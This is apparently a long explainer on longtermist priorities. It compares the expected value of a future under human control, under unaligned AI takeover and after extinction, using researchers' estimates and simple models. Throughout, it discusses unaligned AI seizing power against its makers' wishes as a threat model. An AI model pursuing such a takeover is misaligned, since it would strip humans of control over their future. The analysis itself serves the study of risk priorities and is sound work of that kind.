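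The fact that people want similar things today is weak evidence that a future under human control would be better. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree on them while having different goals. With enough technology, someone who wants the most pleasure and someone who wants people to get what they desire may come to want very different worlds. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more.

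AI could help people think. Each person's AI might simulate billions of versions of them, each reflecting for millions of years. This should clear up many mistakes of fact and logic, which cause a lot of moral disagreement. But people may not want to act on the conclusions. For example, if you learned that after a million years of thought you would decide your partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

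Wealth might make people more generous, because one person can enjoy only so much of it, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires have around $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. Very rich people may also find selfish uses for entire galaxies, such as living for billions of years or building bigger monuments than a rival's. Still, if Greenblatt is right that deliberate efforts create most of the value, devoting 6 per cent of the universe to them could make H far better than P, though most of the possible value would be lost.

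Forethought's main argument against agreement is that people may not reach it whether or not there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If such truths exist, they may be so strange that people won't want to act on them, or even learn them. If they don't exist, people with different starting points have no particular reason to reach the same moral views. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

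This argument is strongest if the best use of resources is far better than the second best. But if thousands of different experiences are each worth at least half as much as the best one, people who roughly agree about what makes life good could still create a mostly great future.

The prospects for moral agreement also affect how H compares with a future under unaligned AI (M). If any intelligent mind that thinks hard enough reaches the right moral view and acts on it, AIs might do so too, and a takeover would be much less bad. If only minds that start with human values reach that view, H could be far better than M. If even humans end up with very different moral views, most people's values will be poorly satisfied in both futures, and H loses part of its advantage.

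### Trade between moral views

People may not need to agree if they can trade. A rich collector who loves Roman coins can end up with most of the surviving coins of one kind, because other owners would rather have the money. Groups with different moral views could make similar deals.

Suppose most people want only a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who hold a thousandth of all power, want to fill the universe with happy minds. If each group took a share of space in proportion to its power, the utilitarians would get 20 million of the 20 billion galaxies. But the majority has little use for other galaxies, so it could give the utilitarians almost all of them in return for something it wants closer to home. Forethought considers such trade the most likely route to a mostly great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify, though only under the right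 conditions. The people who hold the right view could be a small minority, perhaps as few as one in a million.

Trade works less well when everyone wants the same resources. If a hundred equally powerful groups each want as many galaxies as possible for a different kind of mind, none has any to spare, and each gets about 1 per cent. They could do better by finding a kind of mind that they all valued. For example, if two groups each considered a compromise design 80 per cent as good as their own favourite, both would prefer filling the universe with it to splitting the universe in half.

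Trade also gives people a reason to make threats, as in the conflicts between AIs discussed earlier. A society would need rules that allow honest bargains and prevent extortion. Trade is also impossible if one person or group controls everything. Some readers of Forethought's drafts thought that even a dictator would probably discover and pursue what is good, but that would require the dictator to reflect well, care about the answer and give up whatever conflicted with it.

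### Keeping the choice open

Someone who can't tell whether H will be good might still want humans to stay in control for the option value. People might later give digital minds rights, decide to leave other galaxies alone, or hand power to AI successors once they know how to choose good ones. A takeover or extinction would remove those choices. MacAskill similarly thinks the priority should be to reach what he calls "viatopia", a state in which society can steer itself towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future looks like. It might include very low existential risk, many competing moral views, and careful decisions about the biggest questions.

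Option value helps only if the people in charge later are able and willing to choose well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider whether future people might decide not to settle space if doing so would cause great suffering. They would need good values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and enough unselfishness to give up its rewards. They would also have to stop every group that wanted to go anyway. But people with these qualities would probably settle space kindly, so they would have less need to refrain.

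In an invented example, H has a 60 per cent chance of being good, with a value of +10, and a 40 per cent chance of being bad, with a value of −10. Its expected value is +2. If people could always recognise a bad future and end it at no cost, the expected value would rise to +6. If they were wise and united enough to do this in only a quarter of the bad futures, it would rise to +3. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own model, the option of not settling space adds only 0.07 when the value of the future is 90 per cent likely to lie between −0.9 and 0.9.

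*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* collects several versions of this objection. In one, Lukas Gloor argues that if wise and modest altruists control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He worries more about accidents that pass a point of no return before such people can gain control. DiGiovanni adds that if people settle distant stars before thinking carefully about what they want, the distances may make it very hard for them to coordinate later.

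A commenter there notes that keeping your own options open is different from keeping humanity's open. Most of us have some reason to trust our own future choices, but humanity might choose cruel punishments or accept terrible suffering in return for great achievements. Similarly, we wouldn't be reassured if AIs that wanted paperclips paused to reflect on whether to make them green or blue.

Gloor gives some weight to option value. Future people may learn facts that change which risks seem worst, and even after long reflection they may have disasters left to prevent. Keeping control is also easier to reverse than giving it to AIs, which is a good reason not to let them take over by accident. That reason is much weaker if a small group keeps control and never intends to share it, since the group would take away everyone else's options too.

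## What estimates have researchers given for the value of these futures?

The few AI safety researchers who have put numbers on these futures mostly rate a future under unaligned AI (M) far below one under human control (H). They disagree about whether M would be better than an empty universe. All the numbers are guesses, and some seem to conflict only because the researchers chose different zero points.

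### Seven grades of future

In 2022, an AI alignment researcher sorted possible futures into seven grades. Each grade describes what happens to the part of the universe that humans could reach before meeting the borders of an alien civilisation.

| Grade | How good the future is |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | It achieves at least 95% of the possible value |
| Weak utopia | It falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with human civilisations much happier than today's |
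| Pretty good | It is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | It is less good than that but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | It is in the same range of value, but contains little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | It is worse than an empty universe |
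| Strong dystopia | It is about as bad as physically possible |

Zero on this scale is an empty universe, so the grades don't show whether a future is better than the present. If every galaxy were full of lives half as good as a fairly happy person's, that future would count as "conscious meh", even though it would contain astronomically more total welfare than a world like today's.

The researcher gave odds for a case in which humans somehow never build superintelligence. In percentages, they are roughly as follows.

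| Grade | If humans keep control | If aliens may take over |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious meh | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious meh | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | about 0% | about 0% |

The right-hand column is much worse because the researcher doubts that humans without superintelligence could defend themselves. The researcher estimates a 50 per cent chance that aliens take over, a 30 per cent chance that an unaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20 per cent chance that humans stay in charge.

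The researcher's estimate of an 82 per cent chance of utopia under human control is very optimistic, and the researcher admits to being less cynical about people than most. The researcher assumes that people can always leave a failing society and try something new elsewhere. Without that freedom, the researcher thinks there is a big chance that humanity would get stuck in a bad state and never make much use of the stars.

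The researcher's estimates are also less optimistic than they look, because "weak utopia" covers an enormous range. The researcher expects that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse than the best one, yet still puts most of the probability on weak utopia. A weak utopia could therefore achieve 90 per cent of the possible value or less than 1 per cent. Someone who agreed with Moorhouse and MacAskill that most good futures fall far short of the best could accept the same odds.

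### Would an unaligned AI's universe be lifeless?

The same researcher expects aligned superintelligence to produce by far the best futures, followed by humans on their own, then a randomly chosen alien species, and finally unaligned AI. The researcher thinks each of these futures would be much less valuable than the one before it, but is less sure that humans would do better than aliens.

On this view, unaligned AI would by default kill everyone and fill the universe with something like tiny, lifeless squiggles. This outcome is "unconscious meh", so M is close to zero, which is also MacAskill's estimate. The researcher prefers aliens to unaligned AI because evolution selects for leaving descendants, which sometimes leads creatures to care about others, while AI developers select for whatever makes a system capable. But aliens might not be conscious either, and the researcher thinks it two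 or three times as likely that few advanced alien species are sentient as that many are.

The estimate for AI is more extreme. The researcher is about 90 per cent confident that, if someone built hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1 per cent would be conscious. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the theory behind this figure is right, and many such AIs may be conscious if it is wrong. If half of them would be conscious in that case, an AI that took over would have at least a 5 per cent chance of being conscious (0.1 × 0.5), and most of the expected welfare in M would come from the possibility that the researcher is mistaken.

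To show that a system can seem intelligent without feeling anything, the researcher imagines a time machine that tries a random series of actions. Unless the universe ends up full of paperclips, the machine resets time and tries again. From outside, it would seem to plan its factories and defend them against attack, but it would never have a thought. The example shows that something can steer the world towards a goal without being conscious, but it is weaker evidence about real AIs, which can't reset time and have to find good plans by processing information.

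One participant in the discussion of these estimates was surprised by the confidence that the universe would be lifeless. Their own probabilities for M were 10 per cent conscious meh, 60 per cent unconscious meh and 30 per cent weak dystopia. They pointed out that developers often train AIs on goals that mean something to people but aren't quite what people value, such as predicting what humans will say. An AI that pursued such a goal as far as it could might create conscious beings with bad lives, much as in Tomasik's near misses.

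One reply was that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would be unlikely to fill the universe with conscious minds. Such minds are very complicated to build, and far more of the objects with some connection to human behaviour are unconscious than conscious. The reply seems right if the AI's goal is more or less random, but it is less convincing if simulating people is the easiest way to achieve the goal.

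We can't tell from the participant's odds alone whether M is better than an empty universe. They think a weak dystopia is three times as likely as a conscious meh, so M has a positive expected value only if the average conscious meh is more than three times as good as the average weak dystopia is bad.

### A sixth as good as human control

Another AI safety researcher compared H and M with a future that the researcher personally controlled. Ignoring any trade with other civilisations, they guessed that human control would lose about a third of the value. Their wording for M is less clear, but they seem to mean that unaligned AI would achieve only about a ninth of the value. If so, M is about a sixth as good as H:

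(1/9) ÷ (2/3) = 1/6.

On these figures, an AI takeover would lose about 83 per cent of the value that humans would otherwise achieve. If an empty universe has zero value, the takeover would count as an existential catastrophe if Greaves's threshold for lost value were 50 per cent, but not if it were 90 per cent. The researcher calls the figures "incredibly unconfident".

They are fairly hopeful about H because they expect more than half of the resources in distant galaxies to go to projects that altruistic people choose after careful reflection. They think people who never reflect much probably won't care about using other galaxies. They also expect thoughtful people to end up with values fairly close to theirs, and AIs with values further away.

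These fractions measure how well each future fits one person's values. Barnett might give M a much higher score, since he cares about total welfare and doubts that humans are especially likely to promote it. Someone who valued human art and traditions for their own sake might give M a lower score.

The researcher thinks perhaps half of M's value would come from acausal trade and the other half from what the AI itself cares about. A critic in the same discussion was very uncertain but guessed that M would have negative expected value, partly because they give some weight to suffering-focused views. The critic worried that civilisations would carry out threats against one another, and that an unaligned AI might try to manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere, in competition with civilisations that have better values.

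The researcher replied that civilisations have good reason to avoid carrying out threats, because doing so wastes resources. The researcher doubted that extortion would affect more than 5 per cent of usable resources and thought trade might add about 10 per cent to the value of our universe, but was "wildly uncertain" about both figures.

They also guessed that the worst use of a given amount of computing power might be five times as bad as the best use is good. At that ratio, an AI that spent 5 per cent of its resources in the best possible way and 1 per cent in the worst would produce no net value from them. The argument that M is positive therefore relies on the worst uses being very rare, not just less common than good ones.

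### What aliens do to the zero point

The researcher who put M at about a ninth of the value of the best future thinks it would be considerably better than leaving the galaxies unused for ever, but somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilisation from Earth. Both can be true because aliens might use the galaxies if nobody from Earth did.

In the following invented example, a galaxy under human control is worth 1, one under unaligned AI is worth 1/6, and one under aliens is worth 0.4. Aliens would eventually reach half the galaxies if humanity died out and no AI replaced it.

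| Who uses the galaxies | Average value per galaxy | Value compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | +0.80 |
| Unaligned AI | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| Aliens use half, nobody uses the rest | 0.20 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | −0.20 |

M's score is positive if zero is set at an unused universe and slightly negative if zero is set at extinction. Two people who score M at 0.17 and −0.03 might therefore differ only in where they set zero.

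How much aliens matter depends partly on how far away they are. According to the work that defines the seven grades, intelligent life could have appeared on Earth perhaps 100 million years earlier than it did. If expansionist aliens had evolved that much earlier on a nearby planet, they would probably have reached us already. So the nearest ones are probably more than 100 million light years away, and a vast number of stars could remain unused for a very long time if nobody from Earth settled them. This argument is reasonable, but it uses a single planet to estimate how common aliens are.

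### A vote on survival and quality

The Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, held a vote on a related question during its Existential Choices Debate Week. According to *Discussion Thread*, users could say how far they agreed that extra work is better spent on "reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The organisers asked voters to consider where the next talented person or willing funder would do the most good.

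The result is hard to use as an estimate of M, because "our" meant all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI. Under this definition, "we" would survive even if an AI killed every human and then settled the galaxy. One voter thought the definition was so far from the ordinary meaning that they ignored it, and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Another thought preventing AI catastrophes deserved the most attention but disagreed with the statement, because under the definition such work mostly improves futures in which "we" survive. Two people who wanted the same research on AI could therefore vote on opposite sides.

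An organiser suggested counting a world of morally valuable digital minds as survival and a world run by an AI that felt nothing as extinction. A participant objected that people disagree about which minds are valuable, and asked what would happen if only a small part of a mostly mindless AI civilisation had value. Under the organiser's rule, people would have to agree on the value of M before they could agree on what they were voting on.

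People in *Discussion Thread* based their votes on many different judgements. Several who favoured preventing extinction thought improving the future might be more valuable, but doubted that anyone could do so predictably. One worried that their own idea of a good future would look as mistaken in a century as many ideas from a century ago look now.

Some voters on the other side doubted that the future would be good by default. One expected it to be bad on average, so that preventing extinction would increase the harm. Another thought it would probably be good but not "robustly so", and a third wrote, "I genuinely have no idea." A voter with a person-affecting view saw nothing wrong in itself with humans or digital minds dying out.

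### Rare outcomes

Most of these figures come from people who chose to discuss AI risk online and who influenced one another. The participant who gave M a 30 per cent chance of being a weak dystopia said that, before allowing for other people's views, they would have given weak dystopia and unconscious meh more similar chances. Agreement among these estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if people had made them separately.

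An average can also depend almost entirely on outcomes that an estimate treats as negligible. In another informal calculation, a future that satisfied ordinary human values hardly affected the total, because a possible utopia was worth so much more. Very bad futures can dominate an average in the same way. The seven-grade estimate gives strong dystopia a probability of "~0" in every scenario, which means above zero but below 0.5 per cent.

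If the best possible future is worth 1 and a strong dystopia is worth −5, a 0.4 per cent chance of the dystopia lowers the expected value by 0.02, while a one-in-a-million chance lowers it by only 0.000005. Both probabilities would appear as "~0", but the 0.4 per cent chance would make M's expected value negative if M is otherwise worth between 0 and 0.02.

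## How do these judgements change the ranking of existential risks?

The worse a future under unaligned AI (M) is than one under human control (H), the more AI takeover matters relative to other existential risks. If M is worth about as much as an empty universe, takeover is about as bad as extinction, and AI probably ranks first because takeover seems more likely than the other risks. AI would rank below engineered pandemics only if M were fairly close to H in value.

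### Probability times stakes

Suppose there is a chance *p* of AI takeover and a chance *q* that a pandemic kills everyone, and that humans otherwise keep control. The expected value of the future is then

*p*M + *q*E + (1 − *p* − *q*)H.

If extra work lowers *p* by a small amount *d*, that much probability moves from M to H, and the future improves by *d*(H − M). Lowering *q* by the same amount improves it by *d*(H − E). So the value of work against a risk is the probability it removes multiplied by the stakes.

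With H at 100 and E at 0, removing one percentage point of pandemic risk is worth 1. The value of removing one percentage point of takeover risk depends on M.

| M | Stakes of takeover (H − M) | Value of removing one percentage point | Compared with the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 150 | 1.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | the same |
| 50 | 50 | 0.5 | half |
| 110 | −10 | −0.1 | −0.1 times |

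If M is 110, the AI civilisation is better than the human one, so preventing takeover does harm. Barnett claims that alignment is roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, which implies that M is near 100 and that preventing takeover makes almost no difference to the value of the future.

This sum assumes that people who escape the pandemic also escape takeover, but they would still have to get through the development of advanced AI. If they faced a 50 per cent chance of takeover and M were 0, their future would be worth 50, so preventing the pandemic would be worth half as much as preventing the takeover. With a 10 per cent chance, it would be worth nine-tenths as much.

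Preventing extinction and preventing AI takeover can also have opposite effects. Suppose H is −10 and M is −50, perhaps because humans would take factory farming into space and AIs would create even more suffering. Preventing extinction then makes the long-term future worse by 10, while preventing takeover makes it better by 40. Someone who believed this could consider alignment urgent but see no loss in extinction apart from the harm to people alive today. If H were −50 and M were −10, preventing either one would make the long-term future worse.

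### How likely is each catastrophe?

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. His estimates were one in ten for unaligned AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 for nuclear war. These are one person's judgements from 2020, before the recent progress in AI.

Other estimates of the total vary widely. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, from Forethought, cites extinction estimates of about 4 per cent from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 per cent from a survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Both figures leave out takeovers that people survive. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction by 2100. More recently, one AI safety researcher put the chance that AIs seize power against their makers'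 wishes at perhaps 25 per cent.

We can combine Ord's figures with the stakes above, treating his figure for AI as the chance of takeover and counting the other two catastrophes as extinction.

| Catastrophe | Probability | Value lost if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, with M at −50 | 10% | 150 | 15 |
| AI takeover, with M at 0 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| AI takeover, with M at 50 | 10% | 50 | 5 |
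| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 100 | 3.3 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |

On these numbers, the expected loss from AI is larger than the loss from engineered pandemics unless M is above about 67, and larger than the loss from nuclear war unless M is above 99. A person can therefore be quite optimistic about unaligned AI and still rank it first. But if takeover were only 1 per cent likely, AI would rank below engineered pandemics even if M were 0.

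A risk with a larger expected loss isn't always the better one to work on. We also need to know how much another researcher or another million dollars would reduce its probability. If M is 50, work on AI has to reduce the probability by twice as many percentage points as work on pandemics to do the same good.

Companies, foundations and individual countries can each act on pandemics on their own. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) mentions stockpiles of protective equipment, bunkers and a kind of ultraviolet light that sterilises air. Companies, foundations and countries can also pay for alignment research. Nuclear war is harder for outsiders to prevent, because only governments can give up their weapons or change their plans for using them. AI safety and pandemic prevention have received much more money and attention in the last few years, so the easiest projects may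 already have funding.

Forethought argues that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. Suppose that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10 per cent of it. For a problem ten times harder, each doubling solves 1 per cent, so solving 10 per cent takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. For a problem ten times easier, a single doubling solves everything, and few large problems are that easy. This argument is a reasonable guide to problems we know little about, but it doesn't estimate how tractable alignment is. If alignment were nearly impossible, pandemics could be the better problem to work on even if AI takeover were both more likely and worse.

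### What might replace humanity?

So far E has been zero, but if humanity went extinct, other beings might eventually use the resources it left behind. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* judged the chance that intelligence evolves again on Earth too speculative to affect priorities much. Forethought disagrees, and thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. It also estimates about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did.

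Suppose a pandemic kills every human but spares other species. If another civilisation has a 60 per cent chance of evolving and a 50 per cent chance of surviving its own dangerous technologies, and would do as much good with the stars as humans would, E is 30 (0.6 × 0.5 × 100). Preventing the pandemic is then worth 70. An AI that took over and expanded would probably keep the Earth and the stars for itself. If it created nothing of value, M would therefore still be 0. Preventing takeover would be worth 100, making AI the more serious risk by a factor of about 1.4.

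E also depends on what kills humanity. An asteroid 15 kilometres wide might kill every land animal heavier than 25 kilograms, whereas a human virus could leave chimpanzees and elephants unharmed. If large-brained animals are the likeliest to develop a civilisation, the asteroid is the worse disaster for the long-term future.

Aliens might raise E even further. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) proposes an explanation for why humans appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. Some civilisations expand to fill all the space they can reach, which prevents new civilisations from arising there later. Any species that evolves independently must therefore do so early, before the space is filled. In this model, a third to a half of the universe is already occupied, on average, when a new expanding civilisation appears. These civilisations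 expand so fast that one would nearly have reached us by the time we could see it, which would explain why we see none.

This evidence is indirect, and some researchers think humans are probably alone in the part of the universe they can affect. But the possible effect on priorities is large. One calculation, which assumes that our existence is evidence for a universe with many observers, implies that aliens would already hold 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth arrived. If nobody from Earth came, aliens would eventually take 70 per cent of the rest. Only the remaining 5 per cent matters for our comparison, because neither humans nor an AI from Earth could have more. If aliens used space as well as humans would and an AI wasted it, extinction would lose 30 per cent of the value of that space and takeover would lose all of it, so preventing takeover would be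 more than three times as important as preventing extinction.

That result depends on what aliens are like. One AI safety researcher guessed that aliens would achieve 50 to 90 per cent of the value that humans would, and that AIs that took over would achieve only 10 to 30 per cent. If we take the middle of each range and assume that aliens would settle half the space, E is 35 and M is 20. Preventing takeover is then worth 80 and preventing extinction 65.

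A critic found it bizarre to trust aliens more than AIs trained on human writing. The researcher replied that AIs that seize power are likely to be worse than most AIs, but that is not evidence that aliens would be good. If aliens tended to create misery, E could be −20, and extinction would be worse than a takeover by an AI that created nothing of value.

Not every AI catastrophe would keep aliens out, since an AI might destroy civilisation and then break down. Some people suggest training early AIs to have no interest in settling space, so that the stars remain available to others if alignment fails. With E at 30, such an AI would raise M from 0 to as much as 30. The proposal would have no benefit if aliens don't exist or wouldn't do anything good with the stars.

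### Surviving and flourishing

Another way to improve the long-term future is to make it better if humanity survives. To compare this with preventing catastrophes, MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers:

value = *S* × *F*.

*S*, for surviving, is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *F*, for flourishing, is how good the future will be on average if that loss doesn't happen, as a share of the best feasible future.

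MacAskill uses 80 per cent for *S* and 10 per cent for *F*, which are close to his own views, so the future is worth 0.08. Removing all existential risk this century would raise *S* to 1 and the value to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would raise *F* to 1 and the value to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Even raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

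The ratio is also 36 if we compare smaller improvements, such as a 1 per cent cut in the shortfall of *F* and a 1 per cent cut in the risk. If we instead compare adding one percentage point to *F* with adding one to *S*, the ratio is 8. Forethought prefers the first comparison. It is hard to say which is fairer without knowing whether a percentage point of *F* takes more resources to gain than a percentage point of *S*.

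In general, the ratio is

*S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*),

which is above 1 whenever *S* is larger than *F*.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from perfecting *F*, relative to removing all risk |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

If someone thinks catastrophe is 90 per cent likely and that a surviving civilisation would achieve 20 per cent of the possible value, the ratio is 0.44, so survival is the bigger problem for them. Forethought accepts that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that it also fails for people who think the future will probably be close to the best possible if humanity survives.

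Forethought adds that the futures people rescue may be worse than average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. On average, *F* is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent. But if a catastrophe would have happened without our help, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run, and the average *F* is then only 1.9 per cent (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19). Preventing the catastrophe is therefore worth about a fifth of what the 10 per cent average suggests, so it may be a mistake to use the average value of H to work out a risk's stakes. The effect would be smaller for a danger that even a well-run world might not be prepared for.

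### If takeover isn't worth zero

The factor of 36 depends on MacAskill's assumption that M is about zero, but Forethought admits that, on many moral views, the value of takeover is very unlikely to be exactly zero.

Suppose takeover is the only risk, with a probability of 20 per cent, and *F* is still 10 per cent. The gain from preventing all takeovers is then 0.2 × (0.1 − *M*), where *M* is measured on the same scale as *F*.

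| M | Gain from preventing all takeovers | Gain from perfecting human futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 3.3 |
| −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 18 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 72 |
| 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.72 | – |

If AI takeover would be as bad as the best feasible future is good, preventing it is about 11 times as valuable as it would be if M, the value of the future after takeover, were zero. If M were half the value of the average human future, preventing takeover would be half as valuable as at zero. If M were 0.15, preventing takeover would do harm, because the average human future would be worse than the AI one, even though the AI future would still fall 85 per cent short of the best feasible future.

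The way takeover is classified can hide this change. Forethought defines a failure to survive as an event that locks in a value within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If *M* is 0.05, takeover no longer counts as a failure to survive, so *S* rises to 100 per cent, *F* falls to 9 per cent, and preventing takeover becomes a way of improving *F*. Someone could then cite the same problem as proof that flourishing matters more. Forethought declines to make a similar reclassification when an AI displaces aliens, because it doesn't want to win the argument by renaming work against takeover.

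The low value of *F* also makes it more important to improve *M* directly. With a 20 per cent chance of takeover, raising *M* from 0 to 0.1 would add 0.02, as much as preventing every takeover. Forethought suggests choosing goals for AI that would still lead to a good future if people lost control of it. Hardly anyone outside this small field shares that aim, so it will probably remain neglected. Whether it can work depends on how much of what developers teach an AI would survive the failures that let it take power.

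### Can people improve the future on purpose?

MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to working on flourishing. It is fairly clear what would count as preventing a pandemic, but nobody knows what the best futures look like, and attempts to steer society towards an ideal have often ended badly. He therefore recommends aiming for viatopia, which leaves the choice of future open.

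Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these factors roughly cancel out. It also puts the scale of flourishing at about 100 times that of survival. Taken literally, these figures would make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. Yet Forethought concludes only that the two are at least similar in value, which suggests that it doesn't place much trust in the figures.

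Most people badly want to stay alive. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million, so a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American should be worth over $1 trillion to the country. If the danger became obvious, governments might start to spend accordingly. There is no similar demand for putting distant galaxies to good use, which makes that problem more neglected.

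But the same fact makes it less tractable, because showing people a danger to their own lives is easier than persuading them to care about something new. People would also resist changes that take away their money or power, as legal rights for AIs might. A foundation can pay for masks without anyone's agreement, but dividing up space by agreed rules would require laws and probably treaties.

There may also be little time for work on flourishing. AI safety took many years to become a proper field, and this work might be just as slow. Forethought thinks it is more promising if AI that can do most human work is at least three years away. Some questions, including who owns other solar systems, will arise only after AI has become very powerful. By then AIs could do much of the thinking, and today's proposals may be irrelevant.

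The reply is that AI safety once looked hopeless too. A decade ago there were almost no organisations in the field to work for or donate to, and now there are dozens. People can also start with smaller versions of the problem, such as who may mine asteroids. Governments will soon have to decide this, and their decisions may set a precedent for other solar systems.

The growth of AI safety shows that people can build a field from very little, but not that the field has lowered the chance of takeover. AI safety is also a favourable example, since we are less likely to remember fields that people tried to build and then abandoned. It still seems worth at least exploring work on flourishing, because we would lose little if we found out early that it was hopeless. The case for moving most resources away from preventing catastrophes is much weaker.

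### Rankings for suffering-focused views

For someone with a suffering-focused view, both H and M may be negative. Lukas Gloor has worked out what such a person should prioritise. He estimates that this group includes anyone who thinks preventing extreme suffering is 100 to 1,000 times as important as creating the greatest possible happiness.

Gloor puts preventing s-risks first. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the world goes on for ever much as it is now, and a 10 per cent chance that civilisation spreads terrible suffering across the galaxies. Lowering the chance of the second future by one percentage point would reduce expected suffering vastly more than turning the first into a paradise, which would end suffering on only one planet. So people with suffering-focused views should usually try to make the worst futures less likely rather than the best ones more likely.

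He especially favours policies that stop countries and companies from racing to build AI. He rates alignment research as roughly neutral or slightly good if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and as very good if they take care to avoid them. The difference comes from the near misses discussed earlier.

On suffering-focused views, work to prevent extinction from pandemics or nuclear war ranks last. Gloor thinks it may even do harm, since an extinct humanity can't spread suffering through space. However, he thinks 80 to 93 per cent of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay the settlement of space, because survivors would rebuild. The rebuilt civilisation might have crueller values or more hostile governments, but he tentatively judges that this danger isn't enough to make preventing such catastrophes worthwhile on these views.

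That judgement reverses if the rebuilt civilisation would be slightly worse than the original. Suppose H is −10, an empty universe is 0, and survivors recover from 90 per cent of catastrophes. If the rebuilt civilisation is worth *R*, the expected value after a catastrophe is 0.9*R*. Preventing the catastrophe is better if 0.9*R* is below −10, which requires *R* to be below about −11.1. So someone with a suffering-focused view should want to prevent the catastrophe if the rebuilt civilisation would be even 12 per cent worse. We don't know enough about what follows a collapse to rule out a difference that small.

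Gloor thinks we should give weight to other people's goals and cooperate with those whose values differ from ours. Most people want humanity to continue, so he doesn't suggest that anyone should make extinction more likely. He recommends looking for work that can be supported both by people who want the best futures and by people who fear the worst. AI safety is a good candidate, since an AI that lets people correct its mistakes would help both groups. It is harder for them to agree on preventing pandemics if the only reason is the long-term future, but both can support it to save the people who would die.

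### Does high risk make prevention less valuable?

The stakes of extinction are astronomical only if humanity would otherwise last a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think the risk is high now should doubt this. In his simplest model, every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

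*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The whole future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

If people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged, they add *f* × *r* to the chance of surviving the century. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything after it, so the risk cancels out and the gain is *f* × *v*. Halving the risk is therefore worth half the value of a century, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. A higher risk gives people more to remove, but it also shortens the future they can expect if they survive.

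The gain is larger if later centuries are better or have more people. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth 100 times the first, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is worth 4.5 centuries like this one. Even if value grew with the cube of time, roughly as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, the gain would be only about 60 such centuries. These benefits are large, but far smaller than those in *Astronomical Waste*.

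The main reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will drop. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of the present century's value, if the risk is 20 per cent per century until the dangerous period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
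| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Prevention is extremely valuable only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is tiny. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, whatever people do now.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so quickly. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser, but he replies that even a world government would have at most about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with 5 per cent of the world's people has now. Others argue that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. He answers that the gravest dangers come from new technology rather than consumption. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards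 it.

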